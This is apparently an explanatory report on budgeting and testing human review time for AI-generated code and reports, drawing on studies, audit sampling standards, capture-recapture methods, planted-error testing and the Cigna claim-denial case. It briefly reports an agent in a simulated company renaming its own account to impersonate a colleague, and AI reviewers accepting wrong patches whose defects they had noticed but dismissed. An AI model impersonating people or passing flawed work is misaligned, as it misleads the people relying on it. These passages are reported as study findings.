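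Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing an error that people had later confirmed. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, identified the error in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time. A model released about five months earlier did so 47.7% of the time.

Human and AI reviewers seem to miss different errors. The best AI reviewer caught 64.2% of the errors found only after merging, so it would have added a lot to the original review. But it missed a fifth of the errors that human reviewers had caught before merging, so a project that replaced its human reviewers with it would have let those errors through review.

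However, scores fell by as much as 25.5% on 800 pull requests from one large company's private code, partly because more of the errors there required knowledge of the wider system to spot. The test also gave credit if any of five comments named the error and didn't penalise false alarms, so someone would still have to read the comments and decide which ones mattered.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models accept or reject 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. Each model worked at three effort settings, with higher settings roughly corresponding to giving a human reviewer more time.

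| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium | High | Cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 67% | 47% | 45% | 12 cents |
| Sonnet | 65% | 60% | 49% | 5 cents |
| Haiku | 78% | 64% | 51% | 1 cent |

The results for Opus look like the detection curve for people. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, but only one more at high effort than at medium. More effort of the same kind would probably not have made it a reliable gate. The two smaller models were still improving at high effort, so it is harder to judge how many wrong patches they could catch at most.

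The wrong acceptance rates of 45% to 78% may overstate how often the reviewers were wrong. An AI model checked the original requests and judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Without those 32, the best setting accepted 8 of the remaining 23 wrong patches (35%) and the worst accepted 17 (74%). No human reviewers examined the same patches, so the study can't show whether people would have done better. Two of the three authors work for a company that makes an AI review gate, but the results are unfavorable to such products.

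In 111 of the 290 cases where a model accepted a wrong patch, its comments identified the defect that made the patch wrong, but it treated the defect as unimportant or the missing behaviour as something nobody had asked for. The owner of the refund rule could often tell in a minute or two whether that judgment was right, without searching all 200 lines, but only by reading the AI reviewer's comments on changes it approved as well as those it rejected.

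## How to scale review time to the size and difficulty of the work

Suppose the online shop asks an AI system for a ten-page report on why customers return goods, and the report has about 5,000 words and makes 40 factual claims. A manager who budgets review time by length would allow 21 minutes, the time it takes to read the report at the average speed Brysbaert found.

A manager who budgets review time by the number of claims needs to know how long one claim takes to check. *Scrutinizer* (2020), a study of a fact-checking tool, timed experts at the International Energy Agency as they checked numerical claims from a statistical report. Three experts using their ordinary spreadsheets and databases checked an average of seven claims in 20 minutes. At that pace, the shop's 40 claims would take 114 minutes. Four others used the tool, which suggests a database query for each claim, and averaged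 23 claims in 20 minutes.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checking more general claims took 2.53 minutes per claim when they had ten Wikipedia paragraphs to read and 1.01 minutes when they had an explanation from ChatGPT.

| Basis for the budget | Time for the shop's report |
|---|---|
| Words, at 238 a minute | 21 min |
| Claims, with the fact-checking tool | 35 min |
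| Claims, with a ChatGPT explanation of each | 40 min |
| Claims, with ten paragraphs of evidence for each | 101 min |
| Claims, checked by hand against databases | 114 min |

Checking the claims by hand takes more than five times as long as reading the report, and doing both takes two and a quarter hours. The faster methods may also check less. People who read the Wikipedia paragraphs were right 73% of the time, and those who read the explanations were right about as often. But the paper's full title ends "Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong", so the time saved depends on how good the explanations are.

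The experts' time is more reassuring because the researchers had planted errors in a quarter of the claims. The majority vote of the three who worked by hand was correct on every claim. But they could skip claims, and all the claims used common types of formula. The experts also knew the databases, so a newcomer would probably need longer than 2.9 minutes per claim.

With only 21 minutes, a reviewer could check about seven of the shop's 40 claims. Checking seven at random would catch at most 18% of the errors on average, but a good reviewer can do better by choosing which claims to check. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, some drafts contained one wrong figure among nine. The reviewer caught 32% of these errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48% with three look-ups, and 100% with nine, enough to check every figure.

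### What to count

A good unit for measuring the work is easy to count, predicts how long checking takes, and is hard to manipulate. No obvious candidate does well on all three.

| Unit | Cost of counting | Link to checking time | How an author could lower the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or lines | Almost none | Weak across different kinds of work | Write more densely |
| Files touched | Almost none | Weak, since a simple rename can touch hundreds | Put more code in each file |
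| Cited sources | Low | Good if the reviewer has to open each one | Cite one long source for everything |
| Factual claims | Higher, since someone must decide what counts as a claim | Good if the claims are about equally hard | Make vaguer claims |

Line counts predict review effort better within familiar projects than across new ones. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to predict which of 33,707 changes written by AI agents would fall in the top fifth for reviews and comments. When they trained on earlier changes and tested on later ones, a model using size alone ranked a demanding change above an easier one 93% of the time. On projects the model hadn't seen, that fell to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding features such as file types raised the 65% to 83%. An organisation that budgets review time by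 lines should therefore work out minutes per line from its own records.

Even then, size leaves much unexplained. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, used the same public dataset but tried to predict exact amounts of review effort. All the information they had about a change at submission, including its number of lines and files, explained only 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% in time to merge. Neither study recorded how many minutes reviewers spent, and most of the time to merge is waiting.

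For agents that carry out long tasks, the number of steps can be a poor measure of how much review time the work needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague where to find some code. It renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only renaming the account and sending the message changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who gave every step equal time would spend most of the review on the waiting.

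Factual claims are the most natural unit for measuring the shop's report, but two people may count them differently. "Returns rose 12% to 4,000 after the March price cut" could be one claim or three, and it also implies a cause. The shop would need a written rule for counting. The energy agency's report had 1,539 numerical claims in 661 pages, or 2.3 per page, while the shop's had four per page. A budget based on pages would allow both reports the same review time per page.

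Claims that share a source are quicker to check together. *Scrutinizer* uses a cost model that adds the time to check each claim to the time to read each section in which the claims appear. The same approach works for cited sources:

review time = claims × minutes per claim + sources × minutes to open and understand each source.

Suppose each claim takes two minutes to check and each source takes four. Checking the shop's 40 claims then takes 112 minutes if they come from eight sources, and 240 minutes if each claim has its own source.

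When the parts of a work depend on one another, checking time may grow faster than length. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery with AI, suggests a simple model in which checking time is proportional to length raised to a power β of at least 1. If β were 1.5, doubling the length would multiply the checking time by about 2.8. The shop could estimate β from the review times of short and long changes.

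### Naito's score for difficult submissions

Naito proposes combining several counts into one score. His example is a patent application with three claims and ten pages, which places far less of a burden on an examiner than one with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 references. For each feature, he divides the count by the median for past submissions in the same field, to get x, and replaces any result below 1 with 1. He then raises each result to a weight w and multiplies them:

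S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted sum, so an institution could estimate the weights by regression on its recorded review times.

With all weights equal to 1, an application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the median number of claims but a fifth of the median pages and references scores 10, because each factor has a minimum of 1. Without that minimum it would score 0.4, and an applicant could offset a very large number of claims by keeping the text short.

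Naito multiplies because an examiner compares each claim with each reference, so doubling both creates four times as many comparisons. For the shop's report, multiplying would probably overstate the work. Suppose a typical report has ten pages, 20 claims and 15 sources, while the shop's has ten pages, 40 claims and 30 sources. Multiplying gives the shop's report a score of 4, but if each claim relies on one source, the reviewer has only about twice as much to check. Naito recommends an additive score wherever it fits the review records better.

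The minimum of 1 also has a drawback, because it gives a two-line change the same score as a change of median length. Reviewers can use the score to identify unusually heavy items, but not to shorten the budget for light ones.

Naito acknowledges that nobody has validated a composite score like this against actual review times in the fields he considers. The evidence is better for some of the individual counts. He cites a study of more than 200,000 European patent applications in which applications with more claims took longer to examine.

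Applicants also adjust their filings to whatever an office counts. After the European Patent Office introduced new fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A score based on several features is harder to manipulate, but an AI system can already shorten a text to a set length while keeping its content. Naito warns that applicants might learn to get around his score within a year or two.

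Despite these problems, the US patent office (USPTO) already budgets review time this way. In October 2019, it began changing how it allots examination time, which now depends on the technologies an application covers, its number of claims, the length of its specification and the number of pages of earlier work the applicant discloses. The change shows that a budget based on counts is practical, but not that examiners now get the time they need.

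### Using the time a person would need to produce the work

A count of the work's length doesn't measure its difficulty, which can matter more. In the experiment with gym software, people did far better on some short functions than on others. An alternative is to estimate how long a skilled person would need to do the work without AI and allow a fixed share of that time for review.

Epoch AI, a research group, had three AI models make such estimates for 7,524 merged changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It told the models that line count is a weak signal, since 60 lines of subtle concurrency code, in which several processes run at once, can take a day.

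The models ranked the changes by working time in largely the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between their estimates on a logarithmic scale. The number of hours varied much more. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI had no record of actual working times to show which was closer. The models may make the same mistakes, so their similar rankings are only moderate evidence that the order is right.

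To estimate review time from production time, the shop would need a ratio between them. The best-known one comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional work. Across 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one, or 27% as long. Lijo points out that this limits how much time AI can save. Even if GPT-5 took under five minutes per task and every draft were perfect, an expert who reviewed each one would work only 3.6 times as fast as before.

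The average production time comes from experts' own estimates, which other professionals checked. The average review time comes from software that recorded how long each expert took the first time they graded a task. Elsewhere, the paper gives the average production time for the same 220 tasks as 9.49 hours, which would mean review took only 19% as long as production.

More importantly, the graders ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work by quality rather than looking for every error. They had more to read than an ordinary reviewer but could choose the better piece without checking every figure. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't measure what share of errors the graders found. Two graders agreed on the ranking 71% of the time, which suggests that 109 minutes often wasn't enough even to settle the ranking, or that the choice was partly a matter of taste. The 27% therefore measures how long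 people spent and doesn't establish that a review of that length is adequate.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports newer timings for the same 220 tasks, with and without AI. Each AI-assisted time is a single total for prompting, waiting, review and correction, so these times can't be used to update the ratio.

Suppose the lowest estimate of production time for the shop's report is four hours and the highest is ten, the same 2.5-fold spread as for the median Codex change. Taking 27% of each gives 65 and 162 minutes. The hand-checking budget of 114 minutes falls inside this range, but so do many worse budgets. Production time is more useful for deciding which items need longer reviews than others. The shop can then set the actual minutes by timing careful reviews of a few items.

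### When checking is cheaper than producing

A fixed ratio fails for work that is much easier to check than to produce. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, even if a mathematician would have needed months to find the proof. The reviewer still has to confirm that the theorem is the one the user wanted, which may take only minutes.

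A calculation with a known total is also quick to check, but the check can miss some errors. If an AI system sorts 600 refunds into categories, the shop can compare the sum with its bank statement in a minute. This would catch a missing refund but not one in the wrong category, because that wouldn't change the total. Finding a miscategorized refund could mean looking through all 600.

Checking a literature summary can take almost as long as writing one. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on handing research tasks to AI agents, argues that a researcher who checks a summary against the original papers does nearly as much thinking as they would without the agent. Reading the papers is already part of writing a summary, but a reviewer has to do it as a separate step. Review also takes longer when each conclusion rests on more steps of reasoning, because a reviewer who skips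 a step can miss an error that affects all the later ones. Checking every citation still won't reveal an important paper that the summary left out.

Design is also difficult because work can satisfy every item on a detailed checklist and still fall short of professional standards. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found this in *Remote Labor Index*, which tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects that had taken people an average of 28.9 hours. They dropped the checklists and gave evaluators a fixed time to judge whether a reasonable client would accept the whole piece of work.

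Evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but even the best agent then available succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, so they could usually stop at the first serious flaw. As AI work improves, evaluators will be able to stop early less often and will probably need more time.

Comparing the cost of checking with the cost of running the AI system is much less useful. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of automated fact-checking, the cheapest models wrote a misleading article for about 0.1 cents, and checking it with another AI system cost over 20 cents. If writing the article cost a tenth as much, the ratio of checking cost to writing cost would rise from about 200 to about 2,000, but the article would take no longer to check.

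*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on research with AI, argues that checking time depends on how novel the work is, what evidence is available, what the reviewer knows and what would follow from an error, and that it can't be inferred from the length of the output. The shop could apply this by sorting its 40 claims before deciding how much review time to allow. Suppose 35 come from its own sales database and take one minute each, while five concern competitors' return rates and take 15 minutes each. The total is 110 minutes, close to the estimate based on hand-checking, but the five hard claims take up 75 of them. A reviewer who split the time equally among all 40 claims would have less than three minutes for each of those five. If the shop plans to change its returns policy because of what competitors do, errors in those five claims would also do the most harm.

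## How sampling and second review can test whether the time was enough

Suppose a reviewer spends 110 minutes checking the 40 claims in the shop's report and corrects three errors. The shop can't tell whether 110 minutes was enough, because it doesn't know how many errors the reviewer missed. To estimate that number, it can have someone re-examine a random sample of reviewed work, compare what two independent reviewers find, or plant errors and count how many of them the reviewer catches.

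### Auditing a random sample

If a share r of the shop's accepted pull requests contains an error, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all error-free is (1 − r)^n. For r = 1% and n = 299, that is 0.99^299, or about 5%. So if a second review of 299 randomly chosen accepted pull requests finds no errors, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its accepted pull requests contain an error.

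This holds only if the second review catches every error. If it catches a share d of them, the formula becomes (1 − rd)^n. When d is 30%, a clean sample of 299 shows only that the rate is below 3.3%. A d this low is realistic, since Elsheikh and colleagues relied on an estimate that rescreening finds about 30% of missed abnormalities on Pap slides.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean sample needed if second review catches 100% | 60% | 30% |
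|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 199 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 | 498 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 998 |

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, distinguishes sampling risk from nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the risk that the sample differs from the rest of the items, and a larger sample reduces it. A larger sample does not reduce nonsampling risk, which includes the chance that auditors fail to recognise an error in a document they examine. The standard says good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. That may be reasonable for matching invoices to payments, but not for code, since people missed more than half of the defects in the experiments with silent defects. A second reviewer therefore needs much more time than the first, or a different method, such as running the new refund rule on last year's orders.

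The shop will bear an expected loss of $100 per change, and an error costs $5,000, so the loss standard sets its target at errors in no more than 2% of accepted changes. In the table, that target requires a sample of 149 changes with no errors. But a process that meets the target can easily fail this test. With the more accurate AI system, 4% of changes are faulty, and if reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 1.6% of changes still contain one. A sample of 149 would then include at least one error 91% of the time.

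One error in the sample therefore doesn't prove that review time is too short. After finding one error, the shop would need a sample of 473 instead of 299 to rule out a 1% error rate. In the PCAOB's example, auditors who can tolerate a 5% rate may accept a sample of 60 with no errors but may have to reject one with two. A sample of 60 would contain two or fewer errors 42% of the time if the true rate were exactly 5%.

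Population size has almost no effect on the sample size needed, unless the population is very small. A company that merges 70,000 changes a month needs the same sample of 299 as one that merges 7,000, so auditing tends to take a smaller share of review time in large organisations. For the shop, 299 one-hour second reviews would use up all its review time for 18 weeks.

### Sampling in proportion to value

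A simple random sample gives a trivial item the same chance of selection as an expensive one. Suppose the shop's AI system approves 2,000 refunds in a month, worth $200,000. Twenty of them, to business customers, are for $5,000 each, and the other 1,980 average about $50. A random sample of 100 refunds would include only one of the large ones on average. Even if the sample contained no errors, as many as 59 of the 2,000 refunds could be wrong at the usual confidence level. If those included all the large ones, over $100,000 would be at risk.

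Auditors avoid this problem with monetary unit sampling, which selects dollars instead of items. The shop would list the refunds in a row, pick a random starting point and check whichever refund contains every 2,000th dollar. A $5,000 refund always contains at least two of the selected dollars, so someone always checks it. A $50 refund has a one in 40 chance. The shop would check about 70 refunds, and if all were correct, it could be 95% confident that it had overpaid by less than about $6,000:

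3 × $200,000 / 100 = $6,000,

where 100 is the number of selected dollars and 3 is approximately −ln(0.05).

The method is bad at catching refunds recorded at less than their true amount. If the system recorded a $5,000 refund as $5, the chance of selecting it would be one in 400. A refund that the system wrongly refused isn't on the list, so the shop would need a separate sample of refused refunds. The PCAOB similarly explains that auditors can't find unrecorded sales by sampling recorded ones, so they might start from shipping documents instead.

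Pull requests have no dollar value, so the shop would have to weight them by estimated stakes. A two-line change wrongly labelled harmless would then rarely be audited. Choosing part of the sample regardless of stakes would give the shop a chance to catch such mistakes.

### The auditors' risk model

Auditors adjust the sample to the other evidence they have. The PCAOB offers this model:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD.

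AR is the acceptable risk of missing a material misstatement. Inherent risk (IR) is the risk of one before any checks, and control risk (CR) is the risk that the company's own controls fail to prevent or catch it. AP is the risk that the auditors' other procedures miss it, and TD is the risk they can accept that the detailed test of a sample misses it. Rearranging gives TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP), so a higher inherent risk requires a lower TD and therefore more work.

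The table applies the model to the shop, treating automatic tests as the control and the programmer's first review as the other procedure. AR is 5%. The sample sizes assume that the shop wants to rule out an error rate of 5% and that the second review catches every error.

| Inherent risk | Risk that tests miss the problem | Risk that first review misses it | Acceptable risk in second review | Clean sample needed |
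|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 10% | 45 |
| 100% | 50% | 30% | 33% | 22 |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 67% | 8 |

Multiplying the risks is correct only if each risk covers just the problems that earlier checks missed, as the PCAOB defines them. A programmer might miss 30% of all errors but 70% of those that pass the automatic tests, because the tests have already removed the obvious ones. Using 30% would make the sample far too small.

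The model also becomes circular if the shop uses it to test its own review time. A shop that trusts its ten-minute reviews would take a smaller sample, making it less likely to discover that ten minutes was too short. To test its review time, the shop should set the first-review risk to 100%, which gives that review no credit in advance.

### Comparing what two reviewers find

An audit by one person, like the shop's review log, shows how many errors that person found, but not what share of all the errors they found. If two people check the same work independently, the shop can estimate that share.

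Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, gave the argument in a single page. Let M be the unknown number of misprints, and let p and q be the two readers' chances of noticing any one of them. The first reader should find about A = Mp misprints and the second about B = Mq, with about C = Mpq found by both. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives

M ≈ AB / C.

If one reader finds 24 errors, the other finds 20, and 16 of these are the same, the estimated total is 24 × 20 / 16 = 30. Together they found 28, so about two remain. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces the idea to an exercise by the mathematician William Feller and writes the number remaining as (A − C)(B − C) / C, where A and B are the numbers of errors each reader found and C is the number both found.

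The same counts also give each reader's detection rate. The first found 16 of the second's 20 errors, or 80%, and the second found 16 of the first's 24, or 67%. If the first reader had ten minutes, the shop could estimate what share of errors this person finds in that time without having to plant any. The estimate is rough, though. By the usual approximation, anywhere from zero to about five errors could remain. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting such a range instead of a single number.

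Biologists call the method capture-recapture. They estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones they catch again. The method assumes that the two readers find errors independently, which Polya calls "an essential assumption". This requires keeping the first reader's comments from the second, but that isn't enough if both find the same errors difficult. In the earlier spreadsheet example, each person found 90% of the easy half of the errors and 36% of the hard half. If two such readers check a text with 100 errors, each finds 63 on average, and both find 47 of the same errors. The formula estimates a total of 84 errors, with about five still not found, but 21 actually remain.

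Other problems make the estimate too high. If four of the second reader's 20 finds turn out not to be errors, the estimate should have been 24 × 16 / 16 = 24, not 30. The estimate is also too high if the two readers look for different things, for example if one checks security and the other checks the arithmetic.

The choice of reviewers can affect the estimate of remaining errors, and one or both reviewers of AI output may be AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), AI models that assessed cancer research papers tended to list the same limitations as one another, while experts listed different ones. Two AI reviewers might therefore agree closely, which would make the estimate too low. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers mostly flagged different paragraphs of scientific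 papers, so pairing a person with an AI reviewer could make the estimate too high. Neither result shows how much reviewers overlap on confirmed errors in code, so the shop can't use them to correct its estimate.

### How well the estimates did in software inspection

In an early application to inspections, Eick and colleagues did not know how many defects there were, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors said yes, but people who have missed a defect have no reason to think a low estimate is wrong.

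Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) ran a better test in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. Software professionals at a NASA centre had inspected requirements documents whose defects the researchers already knew. The researchers combined the individual results into simulated teams of different sizes and compared each estimate of the number of defects with the true number.

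The estimates were usually too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the best method typically missed the true total by more than 27%. With four or five, the typical error fell to between 5% and 16% for methods that allow some defects to be harder to find than others. The one they recommended is called the jackknife, and its simplest form is

M ≈ D + F(k − 1) / k,

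where k reviewers together find D errors, and F is the number that only one of them found. If four reviewers find 26 errors, and six of those have a single finder, the estimate is 26 + 6 × 3/4 = 30.5. Many errors with a single finder suggest that others had none.

If an estimate of the total number of errors is off by 10%, the estimate of how many remain can be off by much more. If the true total is 30 and the team has found 26, an estimate of 27 is only 10% too low, but it implies that one error remains instead of four.

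Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues report in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most later evaluations also recommended the jackknife, but that experience of using these methods at work was lacking. Few companies would assign four people to a 200-line change anyway. But *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, a simulation study, found that a model allowing the two inspectors to differ in ability led to better decisions about reinspection than never reinspecting. Never reinspecting is a weak standard for comparison, but many organisations do no better.

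Someone also has to decide whether two reviewers' comments describe the same error, which can be difficult when one writes "rounding looks off" and the other names the line. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) shows how to estimate the defect rate without matching comments. The method needs only each inspector's defect count for each item, provided that two inspectors check many items independently. When both are good at finding defects, their counts tend to rise and fall together from item to item.

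### When another reading is worth its cost

A second reading of the same text can help estimate how many errors the first one missed. Suppose the first reading finds 20 errors and the second, just as long, finds eight more. If each reading catches the same share of the errors present, that share is 1 − 8/20 = 60%. The text then had about 33 errors originally, and about five remain.

*Stopping rules for proofreading* (Ferguson and Hardwick, 1989) models when to stop checking a text, assigning a cost to every reading and to every misprint left at the end. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent rare events, the best policy is to fix the number of readings in advance. The average error rate is already known in this model, so the number of misprints found gives no information about the number left. The shop rarely knows how error-prone a new AI system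 is, so it should treat a large number of errors found early as a warning that more remain.

When every error is equally easy to find, the rule is to stop after the smallest number of readings k for which

λp(1 − p)^k ≤ cost of a reading / cost of a missed error.

Here λ is the expected number of errors at the start, not the speed of detection as in earlier formulas, and p is the share of errors that one reading catches. The left side is the number of errors the next reading should find. If ten errors are expected, p is 60%, each reading costs $100 and each missed error costs $500, the best number of readings is four. A fifth would find 0.15 errors on average, worth $77, which is less than the $100 it would cost.

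Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, warned that this can be badly wrong when some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose each reading catches 90% of the easy half of those ten errors and 30% of the hard half. The average catch rate is still 60%, but after four readings 1.2 errors remain instead of the predicted 0.26, and the best number of readings is six.

In Tierney's most extreme case, a reading catches 90% of errors on average, and after four readings 22 times as many errors remain as the simple formula predicts. He gives the standard deviation of the detection rates as 5 percentage points, but the parameters he used imply about 10, so this case requires more variation than he states. The absolute numbers are also small. About two of every thousand original errors remain, instead of 0.1. That difference would matter for drug doses but hardly at all for misprints.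 Tierney suggests grouping errors of similar difficulty and keeping a separate count for each group.

### Planting errors in live work

The planted-error experiments described earlier took place outside normal work, but an organisation can also plant known errors in its reviewers' daily queue. If the reviewers catch 35 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%.

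In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed planting defects in software to estimate how many real ones it contains. If reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted defects, or 70%, and also found 14 real ones, the estimate is 14 / 0.70 = 20 real defects, which means they missed an estimated six. But as Briand and colleagues note, John Musa and his co-authors argued that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If the reviewers caught only half of the real defects, there were 28, and they missed 14.

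Airports have the longest-running example. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described threat image projection, a system the US government was then introducing. It would insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags to make screeners more diligent and to record their responses. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

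In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. The target was a fake threat in 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

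Scores on the fake images distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but they overstate how many real threats screeners find. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than they caught of the fake images. Some fakes look artificial, and screeners may come to recognise images that the airport reuses. Detection of the fakes rose over the four years, but the data can't show how much of the rise was real improvement rather than familiarity with the images.

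Scores for individuals also need a lot of data. At first, about 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last half-year, when most screeners scored close to the maximum, the same reliability took 189 images. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone, which took 159 to 324 images. If the shop planted errors in 3% of its 500 weekly changes and had five reviewers, each would see three a week. Reaching even the 159 needed to judge one reviewer fairly would take over a year, so the shop should use the results to judge the time budget, not individual reviewers.

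Covert tests can also overstate how well people perform if staff know a test is under way. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that when a contractor repeated local covert tests at 40 airports, screeners at most of them did worse than in the earlier tests. Officials suspected that staff had often known about the earlier tests, since some airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. Nearly 14% of airports also submitted no data on fake images in 2013, although the rules required it.

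Planting errors also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. If 1% of changes contain a real error and the shop plants errors in another 3%, reviewers see errors four times as often. Because people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, the measured detection rate will probably be higher than without planting. That helps if the shop keeps planting errors permanently, but a one-month test would overstate how well reviewers do the rest of the year. The shop must also have its software block the merge of any change with a planted error, even if a reviewer approves it, so that none reaches customers.

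### Comparing two time budgets

Planted errors can show whether detection falls when working conditions change, even if they are too easy to spot. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study that used fake-threat records this way. When workload was high, detection dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on.

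The shop could run a similar comparison to find out whether cutting reviews from twenty minutes to ten lowers detection from 80% to 70%. The number of planted errors it needs under each time budget is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The constants give the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 80% and 70%, n is about 290. With only 50 under each budget, the shop would miss the fall about four times in five.

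The comparison could run as follows:

1. Programmers who know the refund system write 580 errors based on ones that earlier reviews missed, each in its own change.
2. A computer assigns each change at random to the ten-minute or twenty-minute budget, and does the same with the ordinary changes in the queue. Every reviewer works under both budgets.
3. Reviewers record each error when they find it. If time runs out before they decide, the planted error counts as missed.
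4. The shop compares false alarms as well, because a hurried reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.
5. Two people who don't know which budget applied independently re-examine a random sample of the accepted ordinary changes.

At 15 planted errors a week, this would take the shop about nine months. The company that He and colleagues studied, with about 7,000 pull requests a month, could finish in under three months. The shop could settle for detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, which would take about 80 planted errors under each budget, or roughly ten weeks in total.

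Suppose the full test finds that reviewers catch 80% of errors with twenty minutes and 70% with ten. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 to 17 percentage points, so the fall is very unlikely to be chance. The extra ten minutes cost $15 of a programmer's time. With errors in 4% of changes and $5,000 at stake, they prevent an expected loss of $20, but the interval runs from $6 to $34, so the test leaves open whether they are worth the cost. With the older AI system, whose changes were faulty 20% of the time, the range would be $30 to $170, and the longer review would clearly be worth it.

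The audit in the last step checks whether the planted errors resemble real ones. Suppose reviewers with ten minutes find and fix 24 real errors in 1,000 ordinary changes, and the auditors re-examine 300 of the other 976 and find four more. If the overlap between the two auditors' findings suggests that together they catch 80% of errors, about 16 remain in the 976. The reviewers would then have caught 24 of 40 real errors, or 60%, compared with 70% of planted ones.

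But with only four errors in the audit, that 60% could be anything from 37% to 84%. To compare the two budgets using real errors alone, the shop would need about 7,250 changes under each, and someone would have to find nearly every error in all of them. Planting errors makes the comparison practical, but the audit can reveal only a large gap between planted and real errors. The shop can narrow the 37% to 84% range by continuing the audit after the comparison ends and adding each month's results to the total, as long as the AI system and the reviewers stay much the same.

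## What the law asks of human review, and review time as evidence in court

A court judging a past review rarely has planted errors or a second review as evidence. It may have little more than a record of how long the review took. The best-known example is a lawsuit against Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, over reviews that allegedly lasted 1.2 seconds.

### How Cigna's doctors signed off denials

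In many US states, an insurer can't refuse a claim on medical grounds until a company doctor has reviewed it. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna handled this review for routine tests. Cigna keeps a list, called PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. Software flags claims that don't match the list, and a doctor signs the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

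PxDx is much simpler than a modern AI system, but a doctor using it is in the same position as anyone who approves a machine's recommendations. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace.

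Cigna had previously paid many of these claims without question, because having a nurse screen the claim and a doctor review the denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the test being billed. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated this would cause 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a doctor costs $200 an hour (an invented figure), five minutes of review would cost only about an eighth of that saving, not counting the nurse and the paperwork.

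Staffing would have been harder, because five minutes for each of 300,000 denials is 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 75 doctors for two months. Alan Muney, who led the development of PxDx, said reviewing each denial by hand would be inefficient and mean hiring many more doctors.

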